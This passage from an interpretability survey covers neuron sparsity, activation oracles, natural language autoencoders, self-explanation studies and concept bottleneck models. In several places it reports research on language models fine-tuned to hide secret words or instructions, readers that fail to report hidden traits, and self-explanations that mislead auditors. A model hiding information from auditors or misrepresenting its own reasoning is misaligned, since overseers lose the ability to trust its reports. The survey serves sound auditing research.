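Goodfire measured sparsity in one model. A group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. They fixed the rise in loss at 2.9 per cent and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. In all four families of *dense* models, which have no experts, the share of neurons kept fell as models grew, for example from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent in Gemma 3. The number of neurons kept rose, because the total grew faster than the share fell.

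| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The group also found that the figure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B understated the share of neurons the model needed. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts at each layer, or 7.8 per cent. But they also kept every neuron in the model's *shared expert*, which processes every token. Counting those neurons raises the share to about 18 per cent. When the group ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12 per cent to stay within the same loss, which is still a smaller share than the dense models needed.

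Expert neurons may also look more selective than they are. If a router sends mostly computer code to one expert, every neuron in it will respond to code, whatever the neuron detects. The group checked this in two mixture-of-experts models by sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens. The group hasn't run this check on the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

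These counts don't contradict Cammarata, whose claim is about how many jobs a neuron has, not how many neurons are active. But even if every neuron has a clear meaning, nobody can read 286,000 of them for each word. Cross-layer transcoders had only 88 or 235 active features per token, but with 88, they reproduced the original model's choice on only half of the test prompts. So far, neither kind of unit gives an analyst both a short list and a close match for everything a model does. A single behaviour may need far fewer units, as the circuit of 200 neurons for verb agreement shows.

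### From readable units to complex behaviour

A list of neurons with clear descriptions still has to be organised before it explains what a model is doing. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that analysts need better ways to group and describe them. Grouping requires some of the judgement that analysts hoped to avoid by using neurons, since someone has to decide which neurons together represent "Texas". Analysts who use transcoders face the same task. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no single feature that was active on all of them, so they often combined features by hand.

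testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts the Goodfire results came from. People want to understand models mainly because they might behave unexpectedly in new situations, and results from ordinary text may not carry over. The post suggests testing prompts that teach the model a new pattern, nonsense, strings known to cause glitches, system prompts and attempts to bypass safeguards. It also proposes a simple standard: an explanation should tell a reader more about what the model will do than the prompt alone does. The Dallas example barely meets it, because anyone who knows the answer can guess the steps. Finding a behaviour hidden by fine-tuning meets it more clearly.

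### Costs and failures

| Units | What the analyst has to train | What the units leave out | When they are most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Nothing | The workings of attention | The behaviour involves thousands of neurons, or a neuron has several jobs |
| Sparse autoencoder features | A dictionary for each layer studied | Part of the activations, and the steps between layers | Concepts split, absorb each other or are missing from the dictionary |
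| Transcoder features | A copy of each MLP, or one copy across all layers | Part of each MLP's output, and usually attention | The prompt is unusual, or the copy uses a different mechanism |
| Weight parts | A decomposition of the weight matrices | Little, if the parts add up to the weights | The split isn't unique, or the model is large |

Training a dictionary takes a lot of computation up front, which Ameisen and colleagues accept because they can then study any number of prompts with the same transcoder. This makes more sense for a company that will examine one model for months than for an auditor with one question, or for a researcher who wants to follow a model through training and would need a new or adapted dictionary for each version. Using neurons also avoids loading a dictionary with millions of features into memory alongside the model.

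Arora and colleagues recommend learning as much as possible from neurons before turning to dictionaries, and including neurons as a baseline in every test of a new dictionary. The evidence from 2026 supports this for MLPs. It doesn't settle which units to use in the residual stream, which has no neurons and where even Linsefors expects superposition. A probe or a dictionary may still be the only practical way to find a concept there.

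## Putting the explanation into words

A person can describe the toy network's h1 by reading its weights, but a language model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, so other language models write most of the descriptions. Some of these models work from outside the target network, by studying the texts that activate a unit. Others, usually copies of the target network, take its activations as input. This raises the question of whether a network can describe itself better than another network can.

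### Labelling a unit from outside

An outside labeller needs no access to the weights. It receives passages of text, with the unit's activation marked on each token, and proposes a description of what the active tokens have in common. To score the description, a second language model, the *simulator*, reads the description and a text and estimates how active the unit is on each token. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, choose the description E that maximises:

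average over texts of corr(a(t), â(t, E))

Here a(t) is the unit's true activation on token t, â(t, E) is the simulator's estimate, and corr is the correlation across the tokens of a text. Suppose two descriptions compete for the same unit:

| | She | flew | from | Paris | to | Tokyo | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 9 | – |
| Estimate from "names of cities" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.99 |
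| Estimate from "travel" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.40 |

"Names of cities" scores clearly higher. But the score depends on the simulator as well as the description, and it measures only how well the description captures what activates the unit. A labeller would get no credit for describing how a unit affects the output, as with the neuron that makes the word "John" more likely.

### Asking a copy of the model

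SelfIE, a method from 2024, explains an activation without example texts. It copies the activation from the target network, inserts it into a new prompt in place of a word, and asks the same network to define that word. This can work because all the layers share one residual stream, so the network may still be able to interpret a vector from a late layer when it is inserted at the start of another run.

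SelfIE needs no training, but its results depend on how strongly the method inserts the vector. When Li, Guo and colleagues used SelfIE as a baseline, they tried five strengths, from 1 to 50 times the original, and kept the best description for each vector. Someone who doesn't already know the right answer can't pick the best description as reliably.

*Activation oracles* are language models fine-tuned to read such vectors. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained them to answer arbitrary questions about another model's activations. The oracle's prompt contains a layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether a review was positive. At each placeholder, the method adds a recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h:

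h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

This keeps the direction of v but gives it the length of h. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5, so v = (0, 20) shrinks to (0, 5), and adding it to h gives (3, 9).

The training data contained about a million examples. In some, the oracle had to answer questions about a hidden system prompt, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. In others, it had to answer yes-or-no questions about a text or predict up to 20 tokens before or after the recorded activations. Training an oracle based on Qwen3-8B took only 10 hours on one high-end processor.

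The main tests used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep secrets. In one test, Taboo, each model gives hints about a word but never writes it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best existing method that reads activations. On a task with hidden instructions, the figures were 59 and 52 per cent. The oracle was not trained on activations from fine-tuned models, so it had to generalise. But on one of the three secret-keeping tasks, a method that needs no access to activations did better. It gives the model a message beginning "The secret is" and lets it finish the message.

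### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles learn from questions with known answers, which limits what researchers can train them on. As Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains, nobody knows what an activation encodes, so there is no direct way to check a description of it. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) relies on an indirect test instead, which is whether a second model can rebuild the activation from the description alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train the two models together:

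1. The target network reads a text, and the researchers record an activation h from one of its middle or late layers.
2. The *verbaliser*, which starts as a copy of the target, receives h in place of a token and writes a description.
3. The *reconstructor*, a copy of the target that stops at the layer h came from, reads only the description and outputs an estimate ĥ.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error ‖h − ĥ‖² and rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to small errors.

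The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the mean activation. If the average squared distance is 0.5 between the activations and their mean, and 0.15 between the activations and their estimates, the FVE is 0.7. The NLAs in the paper reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To make this less likely, both models first learn from summaries of texts written by Claude Opus 4.5, which alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Later training penalises the verbaliser for drifting far from that starting point.

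A reconstructor also lets researchers test a description by editing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a couplet to complete, with a first line ending in "grab it". At the line break, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already chosen its rhyme. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and converted both versions back into activations. When they added the difference to the model's own activation, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd, but the result is evidence that the description captured something the model used.

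NLAs have also helped researchers find faulty training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA descriptions repeatedly suggested that the user was a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language.

### A test for privileged access

SelfIE, oracles and NLAs all usually rely on copies of the target. This may just be convenient, since a copy's layers have the right size and format. Or the target may have *privileged access*, an advantage that comes from being the model being explained rather than from evidence any observer could use. The standard test is to train the target and a different model on the same data about the target, then compare them on new cases. If only the evidence matters, an equally capable different model should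 do as well as the target.

Li, Guo and colleagues ran this test with Llama-3.1-8B as the target. They trained each explainer to write a feature's label when given the feature's direction. The features came from sparse autoencoders covering every layer, and the labels came from Neuronpedia, a public collection. When an explainer's activations had a different number of dimensions from the target's, they added a linear map, or *projection*, from the target's activations to the explainer's.

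A language model judged how well each description matched the label for 1,550 features outside the training set. The researchers also calculated simulator scores for these features and for two kinds of vector that the explainers had not trained on: complete activations, and differences between the activations for two similar sentences. The table gives all scores out of 100.

| Explainer | Match with label | Simulator, features | Simulator, complete activations | Simulator, differences |
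|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned projection | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
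| SelfIE, best of five strengths | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

The target described its own features better than Qwen3-8B did, and better than a Llama model almost nine times its size. It also learned faster, reaching 71 per cent of its final score for matching labels with 0.8 per cent of the training features. With the same share, Qwen3-8B reached 35 per cent of its final score, which was lower than the target's. The Neuronpedia labels scored only 43.3 with the simulator, so they are noisy, and the trained target's descriptions scored slightly higher.

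### Similarity as an explanation

Llama-3-8B has different weights from the target, Llama-3.1-8B, yet it described the target's features as well as the target did. An explainer's success here therefore can't depend on being the target. Li, Guo and colleagues suggest that explainers do well when their activations resemble the target's, and they found that explanation quality rose with this similarity.

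The results for the 70-billion-parameter model support this. Its projection began with random numbers, so it had to learn both the target's format and the labelling task. When the researchers first trained the projection to turn the small model's activations into the large model's for the same text, its score rose from 63.9 to 74.1, and its simulator score for features equalled the target's.

Alignment didn't close the whole gap. On complete activations, the aligned 70B model scored 33.8 and the target 49.7. SelfIE, which uses the target without any training, scored 43.3, although picking the best of five strengths inflates that score. Qwen3-8B did worse on these vectors than looking up the most similar training feature, so it had probably learned the mapping for dictionary features without learning to read the target's activations in general. A shared format would explain all of these results,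 including Llama-3-8B's success, without any special self-knowledge.

Similar activations are a less obvious explanation for another result, because the explainers received only text and had no activations to read. Li, Guo and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as "Hint: A", and trained explainers to predict whether and how Qwen3-8B's answer would change without the hint. They designed the prompts so that the answer changed in about half the cases. As an explainer, Qwen3-8B was exactly right 83.4 per cent of the time, compared with 58.1 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B.

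A copy of Qwen3-8B has one obvious advantage because it can produce its own answer to the question without the hint. This counts as privileged access, since Llama-3.1-8B lacks Qwen's knowledge and doesn't make the same mistakes. But this is running the model again rather than observing how it reached its first answer.

In a third test, which was closer to the network's mechanism, the explainers had to predict how Qwen3-8B's output would change when the researchers replaced an activation in a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of" with the corresponding one from "Rome is the capital of". Qwen3-8B was exactly right in 64.0 per cent of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 54.1 per cent. This test again involves inserting the target's activations into the explainer, so a shared format could account for at least part of the difference.

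### Whether the descriptions add anything to the text

A model that reads activations could answer many questions by recovering the original text and reasoning from it. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) show in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* that some of the usual tests can't rule this out. These tests ask for a fact about something in the text, such as a country's currency. The researchers compared a trained reader, of the kind that activation oracles extend, with the same language model given the text instead of the activations.

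With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answering from the activations and answering from the text alone both gave an average of 64 per cent correct. With Ministral-8B-Instruct, the average was 68 per cent from the text alone and 61 per cent from the activations. The researchers then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations. Answering from these imperfect reconstructions also gave an average of 64 per cent. The activations therefore contained enough of the text to explain the reader's score, though this doesn't prove that the reader relied on that text.

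In a further test, the reader and the target had different knowledge. When the reader had learned something that the target had not, it tended to give its own answer as if that answer came from the target's activations. This could badly mislead an auditor checking whether a model has learned a dangerous fact. Using a reader from another model family doesn't solve the problem. Ministral, trained to read Llama's activations, answered at most 20 per cent of questions correctly in any category.

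*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) says that text recovery makes oracles hard to evaluate. It proposes improvements such as reading several layers at once, but predicts that the largest gains will come from a better training task. Secret-word tests are one way to avoid this evaluation problem, because the word isn't in the text.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of someone writing in English. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen3-8B was more accurate when it read a natural language autoencoder's descriptions of its activations than when it read the text itself.

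A reader that only recovered the text would probably not produce this result. But the information was in the text, since Claude Opus 4.8 inferred it much more accurately from the text alone. The NLA added something that Qwen3-8B had represented but couldn't report when asked. A stricter comparison would use a copy of Qwen3-8B trained to write similar descriptions from the text, because training the verbaliser may have improved its inferences as well as its access to the activations.

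### False claims

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, split descriptions into claims and had a language model check each one against the text. In four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, the text contradicted or failed to support between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims. In one example, the text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gives Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

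These descriptions were still informative enough for a judge that saw nothing else to pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time. When Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs on three models, false claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Training rewards any detail that helps the reconstructor, and a wrong name can still help by indicating that the text is about a singer's real name.

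The objective can also fail to reward a true but partial statement. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the reconstructor must output a vector of length 1. Its lowest possible expected error is:

2 − 2‖μ‖

Here μ is the average of the activations that fit the description. With no description, μ is (0, 0) and the error is 2. The description "horizontal" leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0), whose average is also (0, 0), so the error is still 2. If a verbaliser can determine only that the activation is horizontal, guessing "right" doesn't change the average error, because the error is 0 if the guess is correct and 4 if it is wrong.

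Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description. The noise may obscure whether the activation points right or up, in which case the description "horizontal" helps the reconstructor recover the direction. On three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in information while limiting the growth in false claims.

Bazzani and Mossing took a more direct approach, using a language model to reward true claims about the text and penalise false ones during the last 50 rounds of training. Accuracy improved substantially, and the only clear loss was in detecting concepts the researchers had artificially added to the activations. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

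However, checking claims against the text can count a correct description of the network as an error, because a network may represent a plan, a suspicion or a mistaken belief that the text doesn't support. For example, the most valuable claim in the description of the couplet was the mention of a rabbit before the word appeared. The figures from Lek and colleagues therefore overstate how often NLAs are wrong about the network, although plans and beliefs are unlikely to explain three different surnames. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise looking for themes rather than details, and trusting claims more when they recur across neighbouring tokens.

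### Blind spots and confidence

An oracle can also fail to report what it has read. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, then trained an oracle on the activations of each copy. One might expect the oracle that trained on a particular copy to read that copy best. In the clearest case, it did worst:

| Oracle's training activations | Hidden word recovered |
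|---|---|
| Original model | 94% |
| Copy hiding a different word | 71% |
| Copy hiding the same word | 35% |

The word was still detectable inside the oracle, so the oracle read it but failed to write it. The oracle probably learned to disregard the word because it was present in every training example but was never the answer to a question. The gap was smaller for copies that had learned to refuse all questions about the secret. An auditor who trains a reader on the suspect model may therefore miss a trait precisely because the model always has it.

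An oracle's answer also gives no sign of whether it is a guess. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles on the secret-word task and found that asking them to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 was useless. One oracle gave 100 per cent confidence to both a right and a wrong answer about the word "blue". Asking the question twenty times worked much better, since the right answer came up in 75 per cent of the samples and the wrong one in 10 per cent.

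If the auditor can list the possible answers, having the oracle score each one works better still. This raised accuracy for all four oracles and more than doubled it for one. An auditor looking for an unknown problem can't use this method because they have no such list.

### Models' accounts of their own answers

Most people who want an explanation from a language model ask it why it gave an answer. Without special training, models are poor at some versions of this task. In the hint experiment, Qwen3-8B at first predicted in only 8.6 per cent of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although about half the answers changed. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), small models that were given a few examples instead of being trained explained themselves correctly 14 to 18 per cent of the time on three tasks about hints, moral judgements and refusals.

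Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, published in February, reached a more favourable conclusion by asking whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. A model receives a question, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease, and gives an answer and an explanation. Another language model then predicts the first model's answer for a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without it. The *normalised simulatability gain* is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

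NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 78 per cent, the gain is 0.08/0.30, or about 27 per cent. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, mostly taken from real records, and the gain ranged from 11 to 37 per cent depending on the model. By task, the average gain was lowest for moral dilemmas, at 6 per cent, and highest for diagnosing diabetes, at 43 per cent.

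Explanations could also mislead. In about 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

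To test for privileged access, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

| Family | Gain from own explanations | Gain from other families' explanations | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
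| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Every model family did better with its own explanations, but other models' explanations gave between 88 and 95 per cent of the gain. Most of an explanation's usefulness therefore came from general reasoning about the case. Some of the remaining advantage may come from models seeing their own written reasoning before they explain themselves. The Gemma 3 models don't produce such reasoning, and they had the smallest advantage.

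The remaining difference could also arise without a model observing itself. Each outside model explained its own answer and had no information about how the target had answered other questions. If the target gives a lot of weight to chest pain, it is likely to mention that symptom in its explanations and to rely on it for the next patient. An outside model that had studied enough of the target's past answers might have learned this too.

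### Behaviour in real conversations

In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues describe CHIVE, a system in which an outside language model looks for surprising behaviour in a target model's replies to real users and then tests possible causes by editing the prompt.

In one conversation, Gemma-3-27B explained a function called randomNum(max, min) and misstated the range of numbers it returns, as it did in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it did so in only one of 30. The original names had apparently led the model to assume a range that the code didn't implement.

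Each investigation yields claims of the form "this edit would change this behaviour". A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it changed it by 15 or less.

The researchers first used these claims to test tools that read activations. Claude Opus 4.8 judged 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B from the conversation alone or with a tool. The score is the probability that Opus rated a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. Opus scored 0.814 without tools, 0.810 with an activation oracle, 0.808 with an NLA and 0.812 with a sparse autoencoder. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 0.793 without the NLA to 0.654 with it.

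The same kinds of tools succeed on models with secrets because a secret word stands out when nothing in the text accounts for it. In an ordinary conversation, the cause of a behaviour is usually somewhere in the prompt, and it is difficult to work out which detail produced it. NLA descriptions often mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but they stated the connection for only 0.6 per cent of the true claims.

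The NLA's descriptions sometimes misled the predictor. In one case, a user had not specified a streaming channel, and Gemma filled in "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge the claims. They trained each model once on claims about itself and once on claims about the other, using 23,944 examples each time. Training helped greatly, and all four versions came close to or matched Opus 4.8. But neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it.

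The study also tested explanations written in the models' own words. Without training, the models wrote explanations that did not help predictors, in contrast to Mayne and colleagues' result. After the models were trained on CHIVE's findings, their explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

### Why the studies disagree

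| | Li, Guo and colleagues | Mayne and colleagues | Karvonen, Ong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the models had to explain | Features, changes to activations, and the effect of hints | Answers to simple either-or questions | Surprising behaviour in long conversations |
| What the outside model knew about the target | The same training data as the target | Only that it gave the same answer | The same training data as the target |
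| Advantage of the target | 6 to 25 percentage points over the outside model | 2 to 4 percentage points | None found |

The February and August studies differ most in what the outsider knew. Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage over outsiders who had no data about the target, while Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found no advantage over outsiders who had plenty of data. Both results can be true if the advantage comes from knowing tendencies that anyone could learn by watching the model.

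That can't explain the disagreement with Li, Guo and colleagues, who gave both explainers the same data and also compared Qwen3-8B with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The effect may be fragile, since the researchers who devised the test in 2024 found no advantage on hints with a different pair of models. Or privileged access may show up only after a model has learned how the target generally behaves, which takes more data when the behaviours are more varied.

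The tasks also differ in how easily a model can simulate itself. A copy of the target only has to work out one letter to predict the effect of removing a hint. Predicting how an edit would affect a page of code or a short story requires it to anticipate a long reply before writing any of it, then judge how often the behaviour would recur in thirty such replies. If the advantage on hints comes from running the same computation again, it should shrink as that computation gets longer.

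Two changes to these experiments would help separate the explanations. Researchers could give the outside models in the February design a few thousand of the target's earlier answers and see whether the remaining 2 to 4 points disappear. They could also repeat the hint test with a close relative of the target, as Li, Guo and colleagues did for features with Llama-3-8B. If the relative predicts the target's answers as well as the target does, the advantage comes from similarity, and an auditor could use a related model to avoid the risk of the target misrepresenting itself.

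## Building the explanation into the network

To avoid explanations that don't match the model, Rudin proposes building models that people can follow instead of explaining opaque ones. Several kinds of neural network attempt this by making the explanation a step in the prediction, so it matches the network's arithmetic without anyone fitting a surrogate afterwards. The explanation can still mislead, because a number in it may not mean what its label suggests, even when the network uses that number exactly as shown.

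### Concepts with changing weights

*Self-explaining neural networks*, which David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola proposed in 2018, keep the form of a linear model but let the weights change with the input:

f(x) = Σᵢ θᵢ(x)·hᵢ(x)

One part of the network computes the concepts hᵢ(x), and another computes a weight θᵢ(x) for each. The explanation is the list of products θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x), which add up to the output.

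However, different weights can produce the same sum. Suppose the concepts are the toy network's four inputs. Weights of (2·x2, 2·x1, 1, 0) give the right output for all sixteen images, and so do weights of (4·x2, 0, 1, 0). With every region present, x1 and x2 contribute 2 points each under the first set of weights, while x1 contributes all 4 under the second. The original design therefore penalises weights that change sharply between similar inputs, which pushes the network to behave almost linearly around each input.

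Self-explaining networks learn their own concepts, so they need no concept labels, but a person may not be able to name those concepts. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict ten clinical features, such as bone spurs, from the activations of a self-explaining network for knee X-rays. Its typical error was 0.676, almost the same as the 0.680 for an ordinary network. Networks trained on labels for those features had errors of about 0.53.

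### B-cos networks

Moritz Böhle, Mario Fritz and Bernt Schiele introduced *B-cos networks* in 2022. Each neuron has a weight vector w of length 1 and computes:

output = (w·x) × |cos(x, w)|^(B−1)

Here cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights. If B is 2 and w is (0.6, 0.8), the input (3, 4) points in the same direction as w and gives 5. The input (5, 0) has the same length, but its dot product with w is 3 and its cosine is 0.6, so it gives 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. A neuron responds strongly only when its weights line up with the input, so training pushes the weights to resemble the patterns they detect.

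For any one image the cosines are fixed numbers, so the layers multiply out to a single matrix:

f(x) = W(x)·x

Multiplying each pixel by its entry in W(x) gives that pixel's contribution to a label's score. The network has no bias terms, so the contributions add up exactly to the score. Gradient times input left a remainder of −4 in the toy network, and relevance propagation requires a choice of rules; this design avoids both. It needs no extra labels, and its reported accuracy on ImageNet is similar to that of ordinary networks. But it explains the score only in terms of single pixels, and the map does not show why the image produced those weights.

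### Comparing patches with prototypes

ProtoPNet explains a label by comparing parts of an image with parts of training images. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, whose co-authors include Rudin, designed it to work in four steps:

1. Convolutional layers turn the image into a grid of vectors.
2. For each stored vector, or *prototype*, the network measures the distance d to every cell of the grid and converts it into a similarity, log((d + 1)/(d + ε)).
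3. It keeps the highest similarity for each prototype.
4. The score for a class is a weighted sum of these similarities.

If the constant ε is 0.0001, a distance of 0 gives a similarity of 9.2, a distance of 0.1 gives 2.4 and a distance of 1 gives 0.7. At the end of training, each prototype moves to the nearest patch from a training image of its class, so a person can look at it. The explanation has the form "this part of the bird resembles that part of a training bird, which adds this much to the score". Training requires only class labels. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that ProtoPNet was somewhat less accurate than the best classifiers of the time.

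The similarity is between learned vectors. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that it need not match what people see. They changed each pixel value in selected patches of bird photographs by at most 8 out of 255, too little for a person to notice. The networks still gave the right species, but in one example a prototype of a bird's head now matched the bird's stomach better than its head.

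In the second experiment, which needed no attacker, Hoffmann and colleagues saved the photographs of half the species as low-quality JPEG files before training. The trained networks found strong matches in compressed test photographs but much weaker ones in uncompressed versions of the same photographs. They had partly learned to recognise compression, although their explanations showed only parts of birds. A hospital could have the same problem if most scans of one disease came from one machine. Training on deliberately disturbed images made the matches more robust but lowered accuracy.

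Baniecki and Biecek went further in *Birds look like cars* (2025) by giving bird classifiers prototypes taken from photographs of cars. This lowered accuracy by an average of about 12.5 percentage points, and adversarial fine-tuning then raised it by about 9 points. They conclude that prototype networks only look interpretable, because a person always has to judge what two matching patches have in common. Although anyone would notice that a car part is the wrong prototype for a bird, the experiment shows that reasonable accuracy is little evidence that the prototypes are meaningful.

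### Predicting through named concepts

A *concept bottleneck model* avoids this guesswork by naming its concepts in advance. It predicts in two stages:

ŷ = f(g(x))

The first stage, g, scores the image on each concept in a fixed list, such as "bone spur" or "black wings". The second, f, which is often linear, predicts the label from those scores alone. The toy network already has this form if c1 means "x1 and x2 are both present" and c2 means "x3 is present", since its output is 4·c1 + c2. A user who sees that c1 is wrong can set it to 0, which lowers the output from 5 to 1. There is no such simple way to correct a prediction using concept vectors found after training.

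Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two stages. *Independent* training trains f on the true concept labels, and *sequential* training trains it on the scores that g produces. *Joint* training fits both stages at once, and λ sets how much the concept labels count. On photographs of 200 bird species, the joint version mislabelled 19.9 per cent, the other two about 24 per cent, and an ordinary network 17.5 per cent. On knee X-rays, all three were at least as accurate as the ordinary network.

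The larger drawback is usually the need for concept labels. The X-ray data had ten clinical ratings for each of 36,369 examples, and the bird data had 112 attributes. Newer versions avoid this labelling by taking a list of concepts from a language model and the scores from CLIP. Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025) collected results for such models built on one version of CLIP in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*. The best was right on 79.5 per cent of ImageNet photographs and the worst on 68.0 per cent, while a plain linear classifier on CLIP's features reached 80.2 per cent.

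### Hidden information in concept scores

A concept score is usually a number between 0 and 1, which leaves room for more than a yes or a no. Suppose a bottleneck for the toy network has labels only for c1, and joint training produces this score:

ĉ = 0.8·c1 + 0.2·x3

The score is above one half exactly when c1 is true, so its concept accuracy is 100 per cent. The second stage can multiply it by 5 to reproduce the network's output for every image. The score also carries information about x3, which researchers call *leakage*, but a reader would conclude that c1 explains everything. If a user raises a score of 0.8 to 1 because the concept is clearly present, the output changes from the correct value, 4, to 5.

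In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and Bhatt (2021) traced learned concepts back to the input and found nothing meaningful there, an early sign of a problem with these models. One possible cause was joint training, which pushes the concept scores to encode any information that helps predict the label.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage also occurs without it. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits, then trained a network to output the probability that an image showed a 4 and the probability that it showed a 5. Since neither digit ever appeared, these concepts should not help to tell odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network that received only the two probabilities identified digits as odd or even correctly 69 per cent of the time, compared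 with 50 per cent for guessing. Each probability depends on how closely an image resembles a 4 or a 5, so it carries some information about the image's shape.

Two obvious fixes for leakage failed. Mahinpei and colleagues added an unlabelled slot for a missing concept, but the slot didn't reliably learn that concept, and the labelled scores kept leaking information. Removing the correlations between concepts didn't work either, because representations can share information without being correlated.

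Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure how much more a score reveals about the label y than the true concept c does:

leakage = max(0, (I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y))

H(y) is the uncertainty about the label, and I is the *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. In the toy example, the true concept removes 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the output and the leaky score removes all of it, so the leakage is 0.55.

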